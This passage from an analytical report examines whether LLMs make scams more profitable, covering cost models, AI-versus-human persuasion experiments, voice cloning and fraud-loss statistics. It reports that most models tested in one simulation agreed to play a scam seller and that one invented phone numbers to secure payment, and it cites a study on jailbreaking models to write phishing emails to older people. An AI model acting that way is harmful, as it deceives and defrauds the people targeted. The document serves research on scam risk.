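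The gang wrote to the same million people in both cases, so cheap conversations need not produce more scam messages. In F-Secure's *Scam Intelligence & Impacts Report 2026* (2026), 56% of consumers encountered scam attempts at least monthly, and Help Net Security's *The scam economy has found its AI upgrade* adds that exposure had stayed stable over the past year. Stable exposure is evidence against a flood of new messages, but it is consistent with the model. If the comparison rests on the "at least monthly" category, it would also not show a rise from two attempts a month to twenty.

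Herley's fuller version of the model, in which the scammer scores each target and attacks only those above a threshold, leads to the same conclusion. Suppose the scores rank a person who would pay above one who wouldn't 90% of the time. On Herley's curve, cutting the cost of an attack to a hundredth can then raise the share of potential victims worth attacking from about 5% to about 82%, which is 16 times as many victims. A second hundred-fold cut could increase the number of victims by at most another 22%, because the scammer would already be attacking most of the people who would pay.

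### Smaller sums and smaller groups

Cheaper conversations matter most for scams that take small sums. If each conversation cost $50, collecting a $70 delivery fee would be profitable only if more than 71% of buyers paid. At Squire's 1.5 cents, one payment in about 4,600 conversations would cover the cost. The experiment can't show how often people would pay, because Squire's buyers were not people, but even a very low success rate would be profitable.

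Two software engineers expect cheaper conversations to change whom scammers target. In the Complex Systems podcast episode *LLMs and the economics of Evil, Inc., with Manish Goregaokar*, Goregaokar describes a fake employer that stages several rounds of interviews to steal a programmer's email login. This was always possible, but it was expensive. The host, Patrick McKenzie, whom someone posing as a Bloomberg reporter had recently targeted, thought that in early 2026 a target still had to look like a "rich tech professional". He expected anyone able to buy a $500 gift card to be worth targeting within six to twelve months. His timing is a guess, but lower costs would make less wealthy targets profitable. If one conversation in a hundred yields $500, the average conversation brings in $5, so scammers lose money when each one costs $50 and profit when it costs $1.

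Cheaper conversations also remove some of the protection that small groups have. Herley argued that variety among victims keeps many of them safe. In one of his examples, splitting potential victims into 20 groups, each needing its own kind of attack, cut the share attacked from 34% to about 2%, because each group had too few victims to make an attack profitable. By the same formula, a twenty-fold fall in cost would roughly cancel that protection. An LLM that writes Kinyarwanda as cheaply as English may be weakening the protection of small language communities in a similar way. Scammers can also reuse a proven story in other regions with minor changes, according to *The Anatomy of Scam Scenarios* (2026).

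A gang can also use cheap LLM conversations to screen targets before a person gets involved. KnowBe4's *AI Chatbots Are More Effective at Building Trust Than Human Scammers* describes an LLM spending weeks building trust before a person takes over to ask for money. Suppose the LLM's part costs $1, the person's part costs $50, and only 5% of targets reach the person. The average conversation then costs $3.50, and the gang breaks even if 0.175% of conversations end in payment. So gangs can get most of the saving while still employing people, which fits the mixed operations that Huber and OpenAI described.

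Somebody still has to build or buy the system, and this fixed cost favours large campaigns. A phishing study summarized by Frank on Fraud (2025) calculated that AI attacks were more profitable than human-crafted ones for a campaign aimed at 5,000 people, even after development costs, and could be up to 50 times as profitable with large groups. Profit can rise fiftyfold without victims losing more, so this figure doesn't forecast losses. For example, if a campaign takes $100 from its victims and its costs fall from $99 to $50, its profit rises from $1 to $50.

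### Mule accounts and phone numbers

Herley noted in 2012 that criminals could steal passwords by the million but still had to recruit mules to empty the accounts. LLMs have not removed the cost of mules. In McKenzie's example, a mule keeps 10% of the money. In the $1 example, the gang spends $200 on conversations for every victim who pays, and a mule's 10% cut of $2,000 is another $200. If the conversations were free, the gang would still have to pay the mule $200.

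The number of payments that the accounts can handle may matter more than the mule's cut. If banks close the gang's accounts after 20 payments, the plausible message yields 20 victims instead of 50, only twice the absurd message's 10. The gang would also have a reason to filter again, this time for the people with the most money, because each payment uses up one of the 20.

*The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (Satyam, Siadati et al., 2026) simulates a scammer with 50 mule accounts that can't be replaced. About 30% of the scammer's contacts are AI decoys, which pose as victims until the scammer reveals an account and then report it. Cutting the cost of each turn of conversation to one-eighth raised the scammer's average payoff per conversation from 29.3 to 40.1 in the model's units. But the scammer also stopped breaking off suspicious conversations, so the decoys exposed accounts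 faster, and the accounts ran out after 543 conversations instead of 758. Multiplying payoff by conversations gives a total of about 22,200 units before the cut and 21,800 after it. Contacting eight times as many people a day didn't help either, because the accounts lasted about two hours instead of sixteen.

These results depend heavily on the assumptions. The 30% is assumed, not measured, and in the simulation scammers lose accounts only to decoys. *Send to which account?* (2025), an evaluation of a real decoy system, notes that victims' reports can also expose accounts. When Satyam and colleagues spread the same decoys over eight times as many contacts, the scammer's total payoff rose about seven-fold. Mule accounts therefore limit scammers tightly only if somebody keeps finding and closing them.

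Scam gangs can also buy more money-laundering capacity. Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026) cites Chainalysis estimates that Chinese-language laundering networks handled $16.1 billion in 2025 and grew from a handful of active wallets to nearly 1,800 within a few years. The money came from many kinds of crime, but the growth suggests a shortage of launderers may not limit scammers for long.

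Blocking phone numbers and accounts raises m, the cost of the first message. According to *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* (2026), scammers may choose numbers because they are easy to obtain, look local or are less likely to be ignored than foreign ones. A gang that loses such a number has to pay for another or use one that fewer people answer. In the worked example, with conversations at $1 each, the plausible message earns 9 cents per person contacted before the cost of sending it. The campaign would lose money if blocking pushed that cost above 9 cents, and free conversations would raise this limit only to 10 cents. Squire's 1.5 cents also excludes the cost of a marketplace listing, an account that survives moderation and a way to move the money.

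### Wary targets and rival gangs

If people become warier, fewer of them reply and fewer pay. *Disrupting the scammer lifecycle* (2025), a mathematical model that treats scams like an epidemic, finds that individual susceptibility is one of the main influences on how scams spread. Wary people also protect others by wasting scammers' time, but this protection weakens when conversations cost scammers almost nothing. Suppose public warnings cut the share of conversations that end in payment from 3% to 2%. If each conversation costs $50, the scam is no longer profitable, so a rational scammer leaves the whole group alone, including its most trusting members. If each costs $1, the scammer loses a third of the victims but continues to target the group.

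Cheap conversations also make it easier for new scammers to start. Herley gives the example of an attacker who spends $20 an attempt and succeeds on average once in 1,000 attempts. There is a 37% chance that the first 1,000 attempts find no victim, leaving the attacker with a $20,000 loss. At $1 an attempt the loss would be $1,000, which many more people could afford.

Most of Herley's analysis assumes a single attacker, but new gangs would compete with the old ones for the same victims. They would also need money mules and phone numbers and could drive up the price of both, so some of the money saved on conversations would go to launderers and suppliers. If ten gangs send the plausible message to the same million people, there are still only 50 who would pay, though some may pay more than one gang until their savings run out.

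## Experiments that compare AI with human scammers

The profit model assumes that an LLM persuades people about as often as a human scammer does. If an LLM persuaded only a tenth as many people, and each conversation cost a fiftieth as much, the cost of finding each victim would fall to a fifth rather than a fiftieth. Researchers have tested parts of this assumption, but none of the experiments below compared an AI with a working scammer with the target's own money at stake.

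### What insiders said about the work

Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) came closest in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*. They first studied how romance-baiting gangs divide their work, interviewing 145 insiders and five victims between 2022 and 2025. The insiders were 115 low-level scammers, most of them trafficking survivors, and 30 others, including team leaders, money launderers and AI specialists.

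Insiders described a scam in three stages: finding a target, building trust and taking the money. Low-level workers always handled the first two stages and then passed the target to senior staff. In one division in Myanmar with about 300 people, 87% worked on those two stages.

The paper's abstract presents that 87% as the share of all "scam labor" that software could readily take over. But the figure is a headcount from a single division, and other gangs may be organized differently. It also counts people whose work an LLM might do, and doesn't show that LLMs are doing that work.

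From late 2024, the researchers also asked about AI in 34 of the interviews, and all 34 insiders reported using ChatGPT daily. Workers pasted in drafts or chat histories and used the results to polish their tone, translate messages and answer victims. Fewer than 35% described more ambitious trials, such as one worker using an LLM to answer several victims at once. Nobody reported a gang that had automated the whole trust-building stage, which fits Huber's account of tools that help workers instead of replacing them.

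Insiders said the main obstacle was cost, because trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying an AI company for each message. This seems to contradict the argument that LLMs make conversations cheap. The difference may be partly because the insiders were thinking of what a captive costs to house and feed, while the $50 conversation in the earlier example also counted what the worker could have earned elsewhere. Prices may also have changed since the interviews ended in 2025. Still, the insiders' account is a reason not to assume that every gang would save money by switching to AI.

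Insiders also agreed that the final stage was too important to leave to software, since one mistake could waste weeks of work. Gressel and colleagues expect people to keep handling it, but they also expect the trend to end in "end-to-end automation". The two predictions can't both be right, and the interviews better support the first.

### Seven days on WhatsApp

To test the trust-building stage, the same researchers recruited 32 volunteers, mainly from a university community, for a study of how people form relationships online. They told each volunteer to spend at least 15 minutes a day chatting with each of two people on WhatsApp for seven days. One of the two was really an LLM agent, running mainly on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with software that made it text like a person. Both partners followed a plan based on scammers' playbooks but kept the conversation platonic. Ten volunteers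 dropped out, leaving 22.

These 22 people trusted the LLM more overall (p = 0.007). A gap this large would be very unlikely if people trusted both partners equally. The LLM did best on emotional trust and felt connection. Its leads on reliability and on a scale of online trust were too small to rule out chance.

On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. About ten volunteers (46%) installed the LLM's app, and about four (18%) installed the human's. Gressel and colleagues call this difference significant, but it rests on very few people. By an exact test for paired answers, it is significant at the usual 5% level only if everyone who installed the human's app also installed the LLM's. If one person installed only the human's app, the p-value rises to 0.07. The partners also gave different reasons for installing different apps, a puzzle game from the human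 and a productivity tool from the LLM, so some volunteers may have just preferred the tool.

The choice of human partners matters even more, because they were university staff with six hours of training. The researchers acknowledge that real scammers have months of practice and far more desperate motives. Vice reported the experiment under the headline *AI Chatbots Are Better at Scamming People Than Human Scammers, Study Finds* (Prada, 2026), although no real scammers took part.

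The LLM's advantage may have come largely from its attentiveness. Volunteers sent it 70% to 80% of their messages, and one called it "a very good listener". Attentiveness helps in a scam that depends on making someone feel heard. But a scam compound worker on a 16-hour shift, facing a quota and the threat of a beating, may be more attentive than a university employee doing an unusual task.

After the experiment, the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, and 20 of the 22 volunteers correctly picked which one. Guessing would have produced about 11 correct answers. The researchers attribute this to hindsight bias, and some volunteers had explained away odd moments at the time. When the agent forgot someone's name, it said it was forgetful and the conversation went on. Even so, the two partners must have differed in ways people could notice once they had a reason to look. Choosing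 between two partners when one is certainly an AI is much easier than judging a single stranger, so the result doesn't show that a general warning would protect people.

Ten participants dropped out for lack of time or interest, and a real scammer fails when a target loses interest. If none of the ten would have installed either app, the success rates would fall to about 31% for the LLM and 13% for the humans.

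### Phishing emails

Phishing is easier to test on more people because each attempt takes only an email. *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (Heiding, Schneier and colleagues, 2023) tested emails on 112 participants and recorded who clicked a link. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) ran a similar test of spear phishing (phishing tailored to a particular person or group) on 101 people, mostly from universities.

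| Type of email | Clicked in the 2023 study | Clicked in the 2024 study |
|---|---|---|
| Generic phishing | 19–28% | 12% |
| Written by AI | 30–44% | 54% |
| Written by people using expert rules | 69–79% | 54% |
| AI combined with human expertise | 43–81% | 56% |

AI seems to have caught up with human experts in a year, though more than half of the gap closed because the human emails did worse. Measured from the middle of the 2023 ranges, the AI emails gained about 17 percentage points and the human emails lost about 20. The participants and emails had also changed, so the table alone cannot show how much the models had improved. The researchers' own quality ratings are better evidence of progress. In 2024, the researchers would have changed nothing in 71% of the AI emails, compared with 25% the year before.

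The 2024 tie between AI and human experts is also imprecise. Each group had only about 25 people, so the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from roughly 28 points in the AI's favour to 28 points against it. The AI emails beat the generic one by a wide margin, but the groups were too small to establish whether the AI emails were as good as the experts'.

The AI tool searched the web for each person and wrote them an individual email, while the human experts sent their whole group the same invitation to join research projects. Doing the AI tool's work by hand took the researchers about 34 minutes per person. Nobody tested whether people would have clicked more often on emails that experts had spent that long personalizing, which would have been a closer comparison.

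People who click a link must also take several more steps before they lose money. To estimate profits, Heiding and colleagues borrowed conversion rates from ordinary marketing, where between 0.6% and 7.9% of clicks lead to a purchase, and assumed that each success brought in $136. The widely repeated figure of a fiftyfold rise in profits therefore depends partly on those marketing rates.

In the best-known test on older people, Heiding and Lermen (2025) worked with Reuters journalists to send AI-written phishing emails to 108 volunteers from two seniors' organizations in California. The test included no human-written emails for comparison. Twelve people (11%) clicked, with a 95% confidence interval of about 6% to 18%. The paper, *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, calls these people "compromised", but the link led only to a page explaining the study.

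Each volunteer received between one and three emails, 268 in total, and 4.5% of the emails drew a click. For comparison, the Reuters article, republished by Carrier Management (2025), cites data from the security company Proofpoint showing that 5.8% of the test emails its clients sent to their own employees succeeded. Proofpoint's figure is a share of emails, so it should be compared with the 4.5% rather than the 11%. The comparison doesn't show that the AI did worse than ordinary phishing tests, because Proofpoint's clients sent different emails, and sent them to employees rather than retired people.

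Heiding and Lermen think their result is probably too low, because people who know they are in a study about email may be more careful. According to the Reuters note on methods, the reporters picked the nine most persuasive emails out of several dozen, which would bias the result upward. A criminal could make the same selection, so the experiment is a fair test of what AI can help someone do, but not of the average AI-written email.

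One of the people who clicked, an 85-year-old retired physician, could not explain why, since he didn't need the discount on offer. He had recently entered his card details in a real delivery-fee scam, and his bank had blocked the $200 charge. If a researcher had counted only his click, that scam would have looked like a success for the scammer.

Two studies from 2026 asked for opinions about emails instead of recording clicks. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, participants gave AI-written emails based on social media data an average realism score of 4.17, while a separate group gave archived phishing emails 3.77. As in Heiding's 2024 experiment, the AI had personal information that the comparison emails lacked, which may explain the difference more than who wrote the text. Among 35 AI-written emails, the more personal ones seemed less suspicious.

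*Engineered Persuasion* (2026) isolates that factor better. It compares AI-written messages with four levels of workplace detail and asks people how convincing each message is and what they would do. This design can show which details help an attacker, but people answering a survey about phishing are already thinking about it and may behave differently on a busy morning at work.

### Investment posts

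The Ontario Securities Commission ran the largest of these experiments on scams, and the only one in which participants decided where to put money. The Behavioural Insights Team's *Artificial Intelligence and Retail Investor Scams* (2024) reports that 2,010 Canadians each received a simulated $10,000 to divide among six posts on a mock social media feed, three of them legitimate and three of them scams. Participants who saw conventional scams put an average of $4,361 into them, and those who saw "AI-enhanced" versions put in $5,328, or 22% more.

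Chance is not a plausible explanation for the difference, which has a 95% confidence interval of about $640 to $1,290. The cause is harder to determine because the researchers changed several things at once. The conventional posts contained grammar and formatting errors. An AI tool removed the errors from one post and made the writing more persuasive. Another became a polished AI-generated video with a testimonial. The third advertised a trading algorithm that supposedly used AI, so it tested the appeal of AI products as well as the effectiveness of using AI to sell them.

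A competent human copywriter could also have corrected the grammar. The experiment compares bad scams with better ones. It shows that cheap tools can make this kind of improvement, but not that AI writes better investment scams than a skilled person would.

The amounts themselves mean little, because participants had to invest everything, whereas most people ignore investment advertisements. Someone who couldn't tell the posts apart and divided the money evenly would have put $5,000 into scams. Participants put slightly less than that into conventional scams and slightly more into AI-enhanced ones. Part of their payment depended on how the investments performed, but this was a small incentive compared with the risk of losing savings.

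The same experiment tested two protections against the AI-enhanced posts. A short lesson beforehand on the signs of a scam cut the amount invested in scams by 10%. Labels from a simulated browser plug-in cut it by 31%, to $3,682. People who saw no labels invested more than that in the badly written scams, so the labels more than offset the effect of AI in this setting. But the simulated plug-in recognized every scam, which no real one would, and it also flagged one legitimate post.

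### Cloned voices

Text experiments compare AI with people at a task people already do well, but few human scammers could copy a particular person's voice.

In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) cloned 220 people's voices with a commercial service and played short clips to 604 listeners. About half of the listeners heard two clips at a time and said whether the same person was speaking in both. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, the typical listener said they were the same person about 80% of the time, compared with 11% when the clips were real recordings of two people with similar voices.

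The 11% only roughly indicates how often an impostor with a naturally similar voice might pass for someone else, because the speakers were not trying to imitate anyone. But the difference between 11% and 80% is much larger than any in the text experiments, and it is probably the clearest case here of AI giving scammers an ability they mostly lacked.

The remaining listeners heard one clip at a time and had to say whether it was real. They correctly identified 61% of the clones and 67% of the real voices, compared with 50% for guessing. They mistook about a third of the real voices for fakes, so anyone who relied on their ear to detect clones would also hang up on many genuine callers.

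These clips averaged about five seconds, and the listeners didn't know the speakers. A family-emergency scam uses the voice of someone the victim knows well. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* notes that people have detailed and robust memories of the voices of partners and friends, so a clone that fools a stranger may not fool a parent. But the listeners in these studies were calm and paying attention, unlike a parent who hears a child crying on a bad phone line. None of these experiments tested clones of familiar voices on listeners in that state.

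### LLMs on both sides

Much of the work with the newest models avoids the problem of human subjects by using none. Squire, whose costs for the patio-furniture scam appeared above, had LLMs play buyers with four personalities, from trusting to guarded. The buyer paid in advance in 737 of 1,200 conversations (61%). Eight of the ten models played the seller in almost every conversation, while one refused every time, so safeguards vary widely and don't reliably prevent this use.

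The 61% is a very poor measure of persuasion because the instructions largely determined who would pay. For example, the "cautious" buyers paid in 92% of the conversations in which the seller went along with the scam. Their instructions described paying half now and half on delivery as enough reassurance, and the sellers had instructions to offer exactly that. The same model also played both parts in each conversation, which makes it impossible to tell a skilled seller from a gullible buyer.

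The guarded buyers wouldn't pay without some sign that the seller was a real, findable person. Even when the seller went along with the scam, these buyers paid only 21% of the time. The sellers had no name or phone number to give, but some invented them. One model, Kimi, made up a phone number in 16 of these conversations and received the payment every time. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that they wouldn't trust software with the improvisation needed to take the money. Squire's sellers did improvise, but only $70 was at stake and the buyer's instructions treated a phone number as sufficient.

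*Game of Phones* (2026), which simulates phone scammers and the decoys that waste their time, includes a similar warning about its own results. Because its decoys respond to the payoffs of a game instead of the psychological pressure that real victims respond to, a scammer's strategy that works in the simulation would probably fail on a person.

### What researchers cannot ethically test

The most informative experiment would let an AI and a real scammer try to take the savings of people who had not agreed to take part. Nobody can run that experiment, so the experiments above are all substitutes, and each changes the result in some way.

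An ethics board allowed Gressel and colleagues to hide the use of AI from volunteers because the risks were no greater than those of everyday messaging and the study couldn't work otherwise. Staff reviewed the chats twice a day, and software checked for words that suggested distress. The researchers limited the experiment to seven days to keep volunteers from becoming too attached. One volunteer wrote afterwards, "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real." The study recorded no cases of distress, but the comment shows why a realistic version lasting several months would be hard to justify.

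Consenting to a study can make people more careful, as Heiding and Lermen suggest, but it can also make them less careful, because they assume that a university wouldn't let anything bad happen to them. The WhatsApp volunteers had met both partners through a study, so installing an app for one of them was less risky than installing one for a stranger who had texted a wrong number. The study also required them to keep talking, whereas most real targets stop replying.

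Another limitation is that all of the experiments above that recorded what people did, rather than what they thought of an email, used models from 2025 or earlier. Squire tested much newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5, but on other LLMs rather than people. So there is very little evidence about how people respond to current models. Newer models are probably more persuasive, which would make the earlier results too low. People have also had more time to get used to AI-written messages, and the experiments can't show how much that helps them.

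Researchers also disagree about how much to publish. Gressel and colleagues withheld their agent's code and instructions because criminals could use them, but verified researchers can ask for the code. Squire released everything, arguing that the delivery-fee scam is already well known and that nobody could reproduce the results otherwise. Both choices are reasonable, because a ready-made agent that can hold someone's affection for a week would be much more useful to a criminal than a script for a delivery-fee scam.

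### Persuasion, cost and losses

Reports on these experiments often conflate three claims that could each be true without the others: that AI is as persuasive as a human scammer, that it is cheaper, and that it increases the total amount people lose.

Only the WhatsApp study and the two phishing studies by Heiding's group compared AI's persuasiveness with that of people attempting the same task. In the two more recent studies, AI did about as well as moderately trained people or better, but the exchanges were written and the targets had little at stake. These results are good evidence that LLMs are not too clumsy to persuade scam targets. They are weaker evidence about how AI compares with experienced criminals, and they don't cover the final request for a large sum.

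The evidence on cost is stronger, but the saving depends on whose labour the AI replaces. At the average US wage that Heiding and colleagues used, 34 minutes of research and writing costs about $20, while their AI tool did the work for about four cents. At the Russian wage in the same paper, the saving is about $3. Insiders said that replacing captive workers with AI saved nothing, at least until 2025. *Engineered Persuasion* also notes that a cheaper message isn't necessarily convincing.

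*Deception in the AI Age 2026* makes a claim about the volume of scams, and that claim depends more on what scams cost to run than on how persuasive AI is. Scammers could profit from an AI that was clearly worse than they are at persuading people, so headlines about AI outperforming humans are in one respect irrelevant to the claim.

None of the experiments measured total losses, and a higher success rate would not be enough to determine them. The researchers decided how many people each AI would contact, whereas a gang chooses its own number, limited by its mule accounts and its rivals. Evidence on total losses therefore has to come from records of what people lost.

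## What the figures on losses and AI use show

Americans' reported fraud losses have risen every year since 2020. Much of that growth came before scammers had capable LLMs, and the FBI did not count AI-related complaints separately until 2025. The records therefore give limited evidence of why reported losses rose.

### Reported losses in the United States

Two federal agencies publish the main figures. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, gave its total for 2025 in its March testimony to Congress, *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026). The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) collects complaints and publishes the totals in the *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026).

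| Year | Losses reported to the FTC | Losses reported to the FBI |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | about $3 billion | $4.2 billion |
| 2021 | over $6 billion | $6.9 billion |
| 2022 | nearly $9 billion | $10.3 billion |
| 2023 | over $10 billion | $12.5 billion |
| 2024 | over $12 billion | $16.6 billion |
| 2025 | $15.9 billion | $20.9 billion |

The FTC's testimony has no dollar figure for 2020, but it puts the rise since then at nearly 430%, which implies about $3 billion.

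Sources disagree slightly about how much the FTC's figure for losses rose in 2025. AARP, which represents older Americans, compares the $15.9 billion with $12.5 billion in 2024, a rise of 27%. The FTC says "about 25%". It may be using a later total for 2024, since another AARP article gives that year's losses as $12.8 billion.

Adding the two agencies' totals would count some losses twice, because the FTC's database includes complaints from the FBI's. The FBI's total also covers businesses and some crimes that aren't scams, such as data breaches. Losses from "cyber-enabled fraud", the FBI's term, came to $17.7 billion, or 85% of the FBI's total.

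OpenAI released ChatGPT in late November 2022. From 2020 to 2022, when few scammers could have used a capable LLM, losses reported to the FBI grew by about 57% a year. From 2022 to 2025 they grew by about 27% a year, slightly less than the roughly 30% a year from 2015 to 2020. The fastest growth coincided with the COVID-19 pandemic, when internet fraud reports jumped, according to ASIS International's *Half of 2025 U.S. Fraud Losses Were Linked to Cryptocurrency Scams*.

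The dollar amounts fit the Thomson Reuters Institute's claim somewhat better. Losses rose by an average of about $3 billion a year before 2022 and $3.5 billion a year afterwards. The growth rate also picked up after slowing to 21% in 2023, reaching 33% in 2024 and 26% in 2025.

How much of this to attribute to AI depends on what would have happened without it, which nobody can check. If losses had stayed at their 2022 level, the FBI would have recorded $10.6 billion less in 2025. If they had kept growing at 30% a year, they would have reached $22.6 billion, more than people reported. AI's apparent contribution could therefore be anything from half of the 2025 total to less than zero.

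### Larger losses and missing small ones

Losses have grown mostly because the average loss is larger. Complaints to the FBI rose by 27% between 2020 and 2025 while losses increased fivefold, so the average loss per complaint rose from about $5,300 to $20,700. The FTC likewise attributes the growth in losses reported to it largely to a sharp increase in people reporting losses of $100,000 or more.

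Investment scams account for about half of the money reported lost to the FTC. The FBI puts losses to cryptocurrency investment fraud at $7.2 billion and attributes most of it to criminal enterprises in Southeast Asia that use forced labour. AI may have helped these enterprises, but losses would have risen anyway as their scam compounds grew.

Cheaper scam conversations should also produce many more small losses, such as $70 lost to a delivery-fee scam, and federal records would mostly miss them. In Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026), victims had reported only 3% of scams that took under $125 to the FTC or federal law enforcement, compared with 20% of scams that took $2,000 or more.

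Blockchain data, which don't depend on victims' reports, don't show such a flood in cryptocurrency scams either. Jacqueline Burns Koven, head of cyber threat intelligence at Chainalysis, told a Senate committee in her *Written Testimony* (2026) that scammers had received over $12 billion in cryptocurrency in each of the past five years, including 2021, before ChatGPT was released. Chainalysis's analysis in Asia Times gives at least $14 billion for 2025, compared with a first estimate of $9.9 billion for 2024, while the average payment rose from $782 to $2,764. If those averages cover all the payments, the number of payments fell by about 60%.

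Australia's reported scam losses fell while America's rose. The country's National Anti-Scam Centre put them at A$3.1 billion in 2022, A$2.7 billion in 2023 and A$2.0 billion in 2024. Scammers who target Australians could use the same LLMs, in the same language, as those who target Americans, so something else outweighed any increase AI caused in Australia's losses over those two years. The trend may have changed since 2024, as the tools improved.

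### Why estimates of the true total differ

Many victims never tell the government, so several organizations have tried to estimate Americans' total losses. Gallup surveyed 5,173 adults in January and February 2026, and 5.8% said that a scammer had personally deceived them out of money in 2025. Their average loss was $4,371. Gallup applied these figures to the adult population of 267 million and estimated that about 15 million people lost a total of about $68 billion.

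The average is much less certain than the share. Half of the scams in the survey cost $500 or less, while a few cost tens of thousands of dollars, so a handful of answers can change the average a lot. Gallup's 95% confidence interval for the total runs from $33 billion to $114 billion. Gallup also asked each household only about its costliest scam, which biases the total downward by leaving out any others.

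Gallup's estimate of $68 billion is about four times the FTC's total of $15.9 billion, and underreporting can explain most of the gap. Victims reported 13% of all scams to the FTC or federal law enforcement, and 20% of scams of $2,000 or more. The FTC's total is 23% of Gallup's estimate, close to the reporting rate for those larger scams. The match is only approximate because the FTC also receives reports from state agencies and companies and counts some frauds that Gallup excludes.

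The FTC's own estimate of losses for 2024 goes as high as $195.9 billion. The agency cites research in which only 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a private organization that handles consumer complaints. These estimates depend heavily on the assumed reporting rate. The true total for 2025 would be $69 billion if reports to the FTC captured 23% of the money lost, but $199 billion if they captured 8%.

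The Consumer Federation of America (2026) estimated that Americans lost $148.2 billion to online scams and crimes in 2025. beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) says the estimate builds on the FBI's data and is up 25.8% from 2024. The estimate is 7.1 times the FBI's total and grew at the same rate, so it adds no independent evidence of growth. The Federation's estimate of $6.3 billion for AI-enabled fraud is also 7.1 times the FBI's figure. beSpacific says this fraud "added another" $6.3 billion, but the FBI's total already includes its AI-related complaints.

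Survey estimates of the number of victims differ partly because they use different definitions of "victim". In an AARP survey of 1,696 adults, 38% had been victims of fraud at some time, while 24% told Gallup that a scammer had at some time tricked them out of money. AARP also counted people whose sensitive information criminals had misused. Gallup asked about identity theft separately and found that 25% had experienced it, so the two surveys' results are compatible if some people had experienced both.

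TechRadar's *Scams are getting so much more efficient* cites the security company F-Secure's estimate that 40 million Americans fell victim to scams in a year. But only 52% of the victims in F-Secure's data lost money. If that share applies to the 40 million, about 21 million people lost money, which is much closer to Gallup's 15 million.

F-Secure also found that the number of victims losing money had more than doubled in a year, but reports to the FTC rose by about 15% in 2025, from 2.6 million to 3 million. The doubling could still be right if most of the new victims lost small sums and did not report them to the government, but a change that large in one company's survey needs confirmation from a second survey.

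The number of scam attempts people report depends on how the survey question is worded. Claims Journal's *Americans Are Inundated With Scams. Why Do So Few Victims Report Them?* (2026) reports that 58% of adults in an AP-NORC poll received suspected scams daily, compared with 41% in Gallup's survey. AP-NORC's question explicitly included online advertisements. The difference in wording alone might explain the apparent rapid increase from Gallup's 2025 figure to AP-NORC's 2026 figure.

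### How many scams involve AI

The FBI's new category contains 22,364 complaints from 2025, with losses of $893 million. That is 2.2% of all complaints and 4.3% of all losses. The FBI did not record the category in earlier years, so these figures cannot be compared with earlier ones.

The category includes any complaint that refers to AI. It misses victims who didn't notice the AI or didn't think to mention it. It can also include scams that used no AI, because someone who lost money to a fake "AI trading program" would presumably mention AI even if a person wrote the whole sales pitch. Some of the complaints concern harassment or data breaches rather than scams.

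The FBI says AI-related investment losses came to $632 million, while all investment losses exceeded $8 billion. It concludes from the difference that many victims don't realize how far AI may be involved. That may well be true, but the difference would be the same if most of those scams had used no AI.

Gallup found a much higher share. Victims or members of their households said 12% of scams involved AI or a deepfake, with a sampling error of about plus or minus three percentage points. Gallup asked about AI directly, while people filing a complaint with the FBI may mention it only if it seems important. That alone could explain much of the difference.

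Asking directly doesn't help people recognize AI. Let s be the share of scams that really used AI, d the share of those in which the victim noticed it, and f the share of other scams in which the victim wrongly blamed AI. Then:

Share of victims who report AI = s × d + (1 − s) × f

Gallup's result would fit with AI being used in 40% of scams or in only 5%, depending on how accurately victims can tell. If 40% of scams used AI, victims noticed it in a quarter of those, and 3% of victims of the other scams wrongly thought AI was involved, then 11.8% of all victims would report AI use. If only 5% of scams used AI, victims noticed it in 60% of those, and 9.5% of victims of the other scams wrongly thought AI was involved, the figure would be 12%.

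Both kinds of mistake are plausible. A victim cannot see that a worker in a compound translated each message with an LLM. In the voice-cloning experiment by Barrington and colleagues, listeners mistook about a third of real voices for fakes. I suspect missed AI is the more common error, because text is much more common in scams than deepfake video, but no survey of victims can settle this.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which the UK government commissioned, treats individual cases of AI-enabled crime and fraud as well established but finds that systematic data on their prevalence and severity remain limited, according to a summary by AI Governance Tracker. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* adds that the report documents growing criminal misuse, including scams, and deepfakes that are harder to identify. These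 findings are consistent, because researchers can document more cases each year without knowing what fraction of all scams they represent.

The law firm Hogan Lovells went further than the assessment, concluding that it is "easier than ever to defraud a corporate". Even if that is right, it doesn't show how often criminals do so.

### The claim that AI-assisted scams earn 4.5 times as much

INTERPOL's multiple, from March 2026, probably comes from Chainalysis, which had published the same figure by January. Burns Koven explained the calculation to the Senate committee. Chainalysis looked for scams whose cryptocurrency wallets had links to Chinese vendors, many of them on Telegram, that sell AI tools such as face-swapping software and LLMs. These scams took an average of $3.2 million each, compared with $719,000 for scams without a visible link.

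These figures measure revenue. Chainalysis can see money arriving in a wallet, but not what the gang spent on staff, mule accounts and software, so the calculation can't support the claim "4.5 times more profitable".

The larger problem is that gangs choose whether to buy AI tools, and big gangs have more money to spend on them and more use for them. Suppose that AI has no effect, that large gangs take $5 million each and small ones $250,000, and that large gangs make up 62% of the AI buyers but only 10% of the rest. The buyers would then take about $3.2 million on average and the others $725,000, almost exactly what Chainalysis found.

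Burns Koven's testimony gives good reason to suspect something like this. By the same kind of comparison, scams that used phishing kits were 688 times as effective in dollar terms as regular scams, and those that bought social media accounts in bulk were 238 times as effective. The "regular" group probably contains a great many tiny or failed scams, since a small gang is unlikely to multiply its income by 688 by buying a phishing kit.

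Burns Koven notes that many scammers pay for AI tools through ordinary payment channels, so Chainalysis's comparison group must include gangs that use AI without a visible link. If AI does increase revenue, including them would make the measured difference too small. The true effect could therefore be larger or smaller than 4.5, though selection by size probably distorts the figure more.

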